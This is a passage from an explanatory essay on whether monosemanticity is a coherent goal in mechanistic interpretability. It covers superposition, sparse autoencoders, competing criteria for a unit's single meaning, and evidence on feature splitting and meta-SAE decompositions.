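# Is monosemanticity a coherent goal for taking neural networks apart?

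## What monosemanticity means and how networks are taken apart

Monosemanticity is the property of having a single meaning. A part of a neural network is monosemantic if it stands for one thing, such as text in Arabic script or the colour red, and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical current definition, in which the activation of a monosemantic unit "reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern". The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Researchers in the field usually begin by breaking the network into parts, and they would like parts that a person can understand one at a time. The reason, given by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Monosemanticity*, is that the space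 of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can search or list it unless it splits into independent pieces that make sense on their own.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron in one of these layers takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for every token a layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations. Together these activations define an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a neuron's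 own axis is the direction that includes only that neuron.

Researchers use the word feature for a property or variable that they take the network to represent: that a sentence is in French, say, or that a picture contains a curve. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the strength of the feature corresponds to the distance along it. When several features are present, their arrows add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the combined activation as

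$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The famous illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen". There is a mechanical reason to expect this sort of thing. Most of what a layer does is compute weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, and cannot do so otherwise.

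The hypothesis has a weak form, that some or many features are directions, and a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because a long list of features that are directions is little evidence that the network contains nothing else. The weak form has practical support, since simple classifiers can read many properties off a network's activations with a single weighted sum, and experimenters can change a model's output predictably by adding a direction to its activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

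### Superposition

Taking a network apart would be easy if every feature lay along a neuron's axis. Some neurons in image models do line up with features, such as those that detect curves, but this seems to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. An analyst who knows that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

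The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The architecture fixes the axes, while training picks the feature directions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The directions therefore need not match the axes, and they cannot all match if there are more features than axes.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose two neurons have to store three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature back by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, adding the two products, and passing the sum through ReLU.

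| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

With one feature present, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two, which ReLU sets to zero. With two present, each lowers the other's reading by half. With all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. This is called interference, and it matters more the more often features occur together. If each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, so representing the third feature does little harm. At 50%, two or more coincide half the time and the scheme is useless. The second neuron goes up for B and down for C, so it has no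 single meaning, even though the three features are distinct.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. Their toy model compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then reconstructs it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$. The training penalty is the squared error on each feature, weighted by importance. They gave the model five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a single active feature gives a false positive reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The model needs a negative bias $b$ to push that reading below zero. Without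 the ReLU, the same model never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it couldn't filter out false readings.

Only $n$ arrows can stand at exact right angles in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can stand at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng make this precise for features in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to embed the features linearly and recover them with a linear readout. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, provided few are active together.

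All of this shows that superposition is possible and sometimes advantageous, but not that it occurs in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a unit responds to, and superposition is one possible cause of it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron space, at 45 degrees to the axes, the first neuron's activation rises for both features. Yet two dimensions are enough for two features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

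Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still came out polysemantic. They explain this using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token a quarter of the time and must otherwise split it among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. A method that removes superposition from a network may therefore leave much of its polysemanticity in place.

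### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are in superposition, they are present in the activations but don't line up with individual neurons. Finding them requires a method that can return more directions than there are dimensions, which older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

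The SAE starts from an activation vector $x$, for example the 512 numbers that a layer produces for one token. An encoder turns it into a longer list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Each entry of this list is a latent. The matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, which scores how well the activation matches that latent's pattern. The bias $b_e$ works as a threshold, and ReLU sets every latent that falls short of it to zero. The vector $b_d$ is a fixed offset, subtracted here and put back later. Next, a decoder rebuilds the activation:

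$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary. Each is the direction in activation space that belongs to latent $i$, and the sum adds them up in proportion to how active their latents are. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total latent activity and is scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. In the triangle example, feature B on its own makes both neurons non-zero, but with a dictionary containing the three arrows, it can be described by one latent at strength 1. The penalty is lower for descriptions like the second.

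Researchers care about the number of active latents, called L0, but small adjustments to the weights almost never change this count, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. They penalize the sum of activations instead. The SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate, so researchers fix the vectors' length at one. Even then, the penalty pushes activations below their true strength. Later designs avoid this by changing the activation function. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned cut-off.

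No term in the loss measures meaning. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and researchers hope that sparsity will make each latent mean one thing. This is also a good reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature", though much of the literature calls both features. A latent is what the SAE returns, and researchers still have to find out whether it matches anything the network represents.

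### The one-layer experiment

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, which they described roughly as the simplest language model they did not understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the latent, because the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

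The researchers picked that example because it was easy to check, so the results for ordinary latents are more informative. One of them, without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents, rated how well he could explain each unit over different ranges of activation. The median score was 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. For neurons it was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis at all. One rater from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test also found latents easier to explain. A language model read a written explanation of a unit and tried to identify the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was 74% accurate for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

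The dictionary did not capture everything the layer does. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer provides, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. "Towards Monosemanticity" also suggests that some polysemanticity may survive in the weak activations, and it reports that latents split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. Its main claim is that latents are much more monosemantic than neurons, which one can accept without an exact standard for what counts as a single meaning.

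### From a comparison to a target

The hope of finding meaningful parts is older than SAEs. Barez and colleagues trace the modern version to the "Circuits" programme of Chris Olah and colleagues, which in 2020 described networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. Polysemantic neurons were an obstacle to that programme. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed an explanation for them. It suggested training networks that have no superposition, using dictionary learning to recover the features from a trained network, or combining the two approaches.

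Two months later, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) treated monosemanticity as a quantity to measure and increase. A neuron's score is essentially its largest response to any one feature, divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to four scores 0.25. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, but describes the exact cut-off as arbitrary.

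In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* moved the goal from monosemantic neurons to monosemantic latents. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters, but the reconstructions were still not faithful. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

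Three claims were mixed together: that features are directions, that features are in superposition, and that each unit of a good decomposition has one meaning that a person can understand. Some of these can be true without the others. A network with few features could store them as directions at right angles, with no superposition. It could also compute with directions that no person can make sense of. Smith, replying to a comment on his essay, called linear representation and monosemanticity logically independent, because everything in a network might correspond to an interpretable feature in some format more complicated than a direction. Probing and steering provide evidence on whether features are directions, and the toy models provide evidence on superposition, but neither settles whether a unit has one meaning. Success with SAEs doesn't establish superposition either, since, as Barez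 and colleagues point out, dictionary learning can return interpretable features when there is no superposition.

The claim about single meanings depends on what counts as a feature. The 2022 score works because the experimenters wrote the list of features themselves, so "responds to one feature" has a definite meaning. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and it is hard to say what would belong on it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, would include an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. The second, properties that people understand, would leave out whatever a protein-folding model may have discovered that biologists have not. They settled on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

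It is unclear what a unit must do to have exactly one meaning, and whether the answer depends on the network or on the person describing it. Even if monosemanticity can be defined precisely, monosemantic units may not be the right ones to look for.

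## Five different tests for a single meaning

When researchers call a unit monosemantic, they may have checked any of several things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, finds five criteria in current use:

- Coherence: the inputs on which the unit fires belong together.
- Detection: the unit reliably picks out a particular concept.
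- Short description: a few words of ordinary language cover the unit's behaviour.
- Single causal role: the unit does one job in the network's computation.
- Indivisibility: nobody can split the unit into smaller components.

The paper argues that these criteria are related but not equivalent, so a unit can pass one and fail another. It also argues that monosemanticity is underspecified as a goal until researchers say which criterion they mean. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* had already called the assumption of single meanings hard to state precisely.

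### One latent, five results

Suppose a long text contains 300 tokens about dogs, and an SAE latent fires on 90 of them and on nothing else. The latent passes the coherence test and has a one-word description, "dogs". Its precision as a dog detector is 100%, but it is still a poor detector because it misses the other 210 dog tokens, which gives it a recall of 30%.

This failure depends on which concept we test. Suppose all 90 tokens come from fiction, and the text has 100 dog tokens in fiction. If we relabel the same latent as a detector of dogs in fiction, its recall is 90%, even though the latent hasn't changed.

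To find out what the latent does, we have to intervene, for example by setting it to zero and running the rest of the network. It may turn out that the output stays the same, because the model never uses this direction, and then the latent has no causal role at all. If "barked" and "leash" become less likely as the next word on all 90 tokens, that suggests a single role. But the dog words might become less likely on only 60 tokens, while on the other 30 the model stops predicting a closing quotation mark. The latent would then have two jobs despite firing on a coherent set of inputs. (Whether a unit's role can stay fixed across contexts at all is a separate argument.)

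Suppose the latent has one role. To see whether it can be split, we train an SAE with a larger dictionary and find two latents in its place, one that fires on 50 tokens about pets and one that fires on 40 about working dogs. If any split counts, the original latent fails the test. But the split doesn't always tell us more. Both new latents make "barked" more likely, so the original explains that prediction as well as the pair does. If the pet latent also makes "owner" more likely and the working-dog latent makes "handler" more likely, we need the pair to explain the model's choice between those words, because the original has only one direction, roughly an average of the two.

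Other units fail the opposite tests. For example, a unit might fire on chess notation and French surnames, and its only effect might be to make a full stop less likely. This unit does a single job, even though its inputs seem unrelated and the only short way to describe it is by its effect.

### What the common scores measure

Many of the scores reported as monosemanticity measure coherence, short description, or a mixture of the two. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which takes apart the weights of CLIP, a model of images and text, gives a language model a list of short phrases associated with a unit and asks it to name the dominant theme in one to five words, or answer "none", and to rate the list from 1 to 5. A unit with a coherent theme that takes twelve words to state doesn't fit this test well. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use MonoScore, which compares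 the samples in a dataset pair by pair, and show how to compute it exactly in one pass over the data. Pach, Karthik and colleagues have their own framework for scoring single neurons in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) have another score for language models in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*. Two papers can therefore both report an increase in monosemanticity while measuring different properties.

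A latent can also pass such a test by chance, depending on which tokens are sampled. Usually, a language model writes an explanation based on the latent's strongest examples, and a second step checks whether the explanation predicts where the latent fires in fresh text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the check uses 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that none of them mentions either. An explanation that names only Socrates would then be right on every token, because it predicts that the latent is off.

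Averaging over a whole dictionary can also hide problems, because the average usually weights every latent equally. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, but in the median SAE the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of each other. A dictionary can therefore score well on average even when the latents that appear most prominently in explanations are its worst.

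### Matching concepts to units and units to concepts

An analyst can run the detection test in two directions, either starting from a concept and looking for the unit that fits it best, or starting from a unit and looking for the concept that fits it best. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines monosemantic neurons as those in a one-to-one correlation with their input features. This definition assumes that both searches return the same pairs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the two searches can return different pairs.

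Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In their illustration, latents N1, N2 and N4 fire on every tiger. If we start from "tiger", N4 is one of the latents we find. But N4 also fires on cars, so if we start from N4, we get "tigers and cars".

A combination of latents can sometimes pick out a concept that no single latent does. Suppose we collect the inputs on which every latent that fires on all tigers is active. No other set of latents in this dictionary, firing together, gives a smaller region that still contains all the tigers. If N1 or N2 stays off for cars, this region excludes cars, even though N4 is still polysemantic. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if one flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A combination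 can use several boundaries to isolate a concept surrounded by others. For one such concept in synthetic data, the best single latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and a combination of seven reached 0.887. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. The dog latent would score 0.46.) A latent can therefore do badly on its own and still provide a boundary necessary to the combination.

How often the two directions disagree depends on how the concepts overlap. In synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues selected a unit for each concept, then relabelled the unit with the concept that fitted it best. When a concept's region contained another whole concept, the new label differed from the old one in 83% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 80% with TopK SAEs. When a concept lay inside another's region and contained no others, the labels differed in 2.5% and 4.8% of cases, respectively.

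The mismatch also appears in a real language model. The researchers examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 169,000 tokens labeled by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching their letter. The latent for "b" also fired on `getBean` and `listBox`, so it seems to track something like "b near the start". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. When the researchers went from a concept to a latent and back, they reached the original concept 0.3% of the time.

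*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern for HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts break word meanings into basic components. A few units correspond to a whole component, but most components are spread over several units in different layers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, because the inputs that activate a latent form a concept of their own whether or not we have a word for it. I think this is right about the "b" latent, where a slightly different label removes the apparent impurity. But it is too broad as a general rule. If every set of inputs counts as one concept, every unit is monosemantic, including the neuron from the one-layer experiment that responds to academic citations and Korean text. We need a reason beyond the sets themselves to treat one as a single concept and another as a mixture.

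### Separability: one criterion at work

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use a relative of the detection test. They ask how well a unit's activation reveals which of several concepts is present. One of their datasets, AG News, sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. For each unit, they collect the activations for each class and compare the resulting distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

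$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations for class $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A unit that perfectly separates world and sports from business and science, but has the same distribution for both classes in each pair, scores $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71.

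The researchers compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B with the latents of SAEs for the same model. On AG News the average score was 0.366 for neurons, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on all five datasets, though the gain was much smaller for emotions, from 0.322 to 0.446 with the larger SAE. A cruder count gave a similar result. When the researchers listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, all four lists had about 38% of their units in common for neurons and about 18% for latents of the smaller SAE.

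This is decent evidence that latents are more selective than neurons, but a high score does not require a single meaning. A neuron with an activation of about 10 for world news, 20 for sports, 30 for business and 40 for science scores 1, although it responds to all four topics. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic. One could argue in their defense that it represents one variable, the article's topic, which has four values. Someone who wants each unit to stand for one concept would call the same neuron polysemantic.

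The score also depends on the labels. The researchers assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one class, so a latent that fires only on tennis and boxing scores 1 on AG News, where both count as sports. Latents that fire rarely are more likely to meet this condition by chance, which may account for part of the SAEs' advantage.

The study's most useful test is whether separability predicts the effects of an intervention. The researchers tried to erase one concept at a time and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that concept than on the others. Across Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, this difference correlated with separability at 0.77 when the intervention suppressed activations selectively, and at 0.66 when it set whole units to zero. The selective method, which the paper introduces, worked better on SAEs than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting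 units to zero did so in only 19 of 40. Separability therefore gives some information about causal effects, but each intervention acts on many units at once, so a precise erasure doesn't establish that any one of them has a single role.

### The two-criterion definition

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* sorts the criteria into three kinds. Some give inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. According to the paper, only two are constitutive, meaning that they define what monosemanticity is. First, the unit must correspond to exactly one variable that causally affects what the model computes. Second, splitting the unit into smaller parts must not "improve the explanation at the chosen level of grain".

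Under this definition, the dog latent can be monosemantic despite its 30% recall, provided it has one role in the computation. The unit that makes full stops less likely can qualify too, despite its odd inputs. A short description is most naturally treated as an aid to understanding rather than a requirement, since a unit in a protein-folding model might represent one quantity that takes a page to define. The definition also settles some disputes. If one team finds that a latent fires on a coherent set of inputs and another finds that it has two causal roles, both measurements can be right, but the latent isn't monosemantic because it has two roles.

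It is less obvious what counts as a single variable. Suppose part of a network computes two numbers, $p$ and $q$. We can describe the same computation using their sum, $p+q$, and their difference, $p-q$, because either pair determines the other. A unit that carries $p+q$ carries one variable in the second description but a mixture of two in the first. If the later layers use only the sum, the sum is the variable that matters. But if one later component uses $p$ and another uses $p+q$, the way the later layers use these variables gives us no reason to prefer either description.

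*Representational Atoms* makes a related requirement precise without mentioning meaning. It proves that distinct combinations of units remain distinguishable if at most $K$ units are active at a time and the overlap between any two directions is less than $1/(2K-1)$. The three arrows from the triangle example overlap by 0.5 in absolute value, which is above the limit of 1/3 for two active units, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Features A and B at strength 1 together produce the pair (0.5, 0.87), and so does feature C alone at strength −1. If negative strengths are possible, nobody can tell from the stored pair which combination produced it. With 50 active units, the limit falls to about 0.01. The paper measures overlap in a geometry derived from the network's activations, however, which can differ from the ordinary angle. The paper treats this distinctness as necessary for a unique interpretation,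 but it isn't sufficient, because a unit can be easy to tell apart from all others and still respond to unrelated inputs.

### Whether the analyst chooses the answer

The word "chosen" in the definition looks like a serious concession, because it seems to let an analyst make a latent monosemantic by picking a convenient question. For example, the dog latent passes if we want to explain "barked" but fails if we want to explain the choice between "owner" and "handler".

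I don't think that follows, because she picks only the question. Once she has asked about "owner" and "handler", whether the split helps depends on the network, and it may not. Zhang and Wang similarly define monosemanticity for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They add that we can check it directly only where we know the concepts and how they relate to the units, as we do for the toy networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. For an open-ended language model, the available evidence depends on the level of detail, the test inputs and the models that write and grade the explanations.

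The choice of grain does become a problem if the analyst makes it after seeing the unit. If the grain is coarse enough, almost any unit counts as having a single meaning. Even the neuron that responds to citations and Korean would pass if we only wanted to explain that the model is processing text. The analyst should therefore fix the grain in advance, preferably by specifying which behaviour she wants to explain and how accurately the explanation must predict it.

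The word "improve" raises a harder problem. Two latents that share the direction of one latent can reproduce whatever it does, so the best split never makes an explanation less accurate and will often make it slightly more accurate. If every gain in accuracy counted, very few units would pass, especially since latents do split when dictionaries grow. The definition needs a way to weigh accuracy against the added complexity of an extra part, and we can't get one from the network. Suppose splitting the dog latent reduces the error in our predictions by 1%. Someone summarising the model would not bother with the second latent, but someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour might well want it.

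Monosemanticity is a coherent property once the grain and this exchange rate are fixed, but it is relative to those choices. A dictionary of 4,000 latents and another of 100,000 could both be monosemantic, each at its own grain, and we could not tell from the definition which of them contains the network's own units.

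## The argument that any unit can be split further

One objection is that no dictionary of any size could contain the network's own units. "Dog" looks like a simple concept, but we could equally treat it as a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" as a compound of racing dogs and pets. In the other direction, dogs and cats merge into pets, and pets and livestock into domestic animals. No level in this series is obviously the simple one. Applied to SAEs, the argument runs as follows:

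1. Any concept divides into narrower concepts, and merges with others into broader ones.
2. As a dictionary grows, narrower latents replace broad ones.
3. In the limit, there is one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary reconstructs every activation with a single active latent, but it is just a copy of the data.
4. So no dictionary size is the right one, and a latent has a single meaning only relative to a size that the analyst picked.

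Concepts do seem to divide, but a network that recognises dogs may not distinguish greyhounds from other breeds. Experiments have to settle whether larger dictionaries keep dividing concepts. Even if they do, the argument also has to assume that only size makes one dictionary better than another. If other qualities matter, one dictionary could be the best even though larger ones would split its units further.

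### Feature splitting in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues found that a concept with one latent in a small dictionary could have several in a larger one, and they introduced the term feature splitting for this. They enlarged the dictionary for their one-layer model from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, with the sparsity coefficient held fixed. Their main example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one latent for it, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

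Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives digits a much lower weight. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. It fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

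The latent for "the" in mathematical prose split in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, a single latent promotes generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest has one latent for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in writing about gravitation, which promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". These narrower latents describe the model's predictions better than the broad one.

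Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next. The pattern is therefore more complex than a tree, and dictionaries of different sizes can differ in where the boundaries lie as well as in detail. They still conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, but conceded that on some theories the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. For example, if the network stores a quantity as a continuous curve, a dictionary of separate directions could go on dividing it without end. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this possibility.

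Splitting can stop, at least in small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the worry that it never ends to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. To test this, the researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, and at 10 the features disappeared. Because the task limits how many meaningful features there can be, the researchers could recognise the extra ones as spurious. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a language model, so nobody can be sure which coefficient is appropriate.

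### What a larger dictionary adds

Splitting is only part of what happens when a dictionary grows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs ever find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. They tested completeness with SAE stitching, in which they added a latent from one SAE to another and measured the reconstruction error again. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents.

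Suppose we add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind of latent a reconstruction latent, and swap it for its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

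The team applied this to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a latent from a larger GPT-2 dictionary as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. They chose both thresholds after exploratory tests, and the sorting predicts a latent's effect on the error well but not perfectly.

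When the SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents were novel. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When "make sure" was present, the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 on other inputs. The smaller SAE had largely missed the phrase, rather than representing it with a broader latent.

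This counts against the idea that a small dictionary gives a complete but coarse summary. It also counts against the splitting argument's assumption that a larger dictionary re-describes the same content in finer pieces. The error fell each time the dictionary doubled in size, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so no size in this range was clearly sufficient. The reductions shrank from 0.50 at the first doubling to 0.07 at the last, which leaves open whether some larger dictionary would be complete.

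Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Dictionaries of the same size therefore divide things up in fairly reproducible ways. Many latents also had close matches across the 768 and 1,536 dictionaries. But some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combined broader latents rather than subdividing a single one.

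### Taking latents apart with a second autoencoder

To investigate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 SAE dictionaries from a dictionary of only 2,304 meta-latents. It used about four meta-latents per direction.

A latent that fires on Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Those for a latent about the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To check whether the decompositions made sense more generally, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent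 from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary can therefore be approximated well as sums of latents from a small one, which is strong evidence that they are not atomic in the geometric sense.

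This decomposition is weaker evidence that the network builds Einstein out of scientists and Germany. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so without the capital E, the list of parts does not identify Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include much of what distinguishes one physicist from another. The method also examines only directions, so it cannot show whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole or to its components separately.

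Training also affects how decomposable an SAE's latents are. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalising latents that the meta-SAE can rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this raised automated interpretability scores by 7.6% and increased the degradation of the model's predictions by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the decomposability that Leask and colleagues found may therefore come from the usual training objective.

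### Colours, shapes and the sparsity penalty

Leask and colleagues explain the compound latents with a small example, in which a network represents one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describes a blue square with two of them. Another has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describes the blue square with just one.

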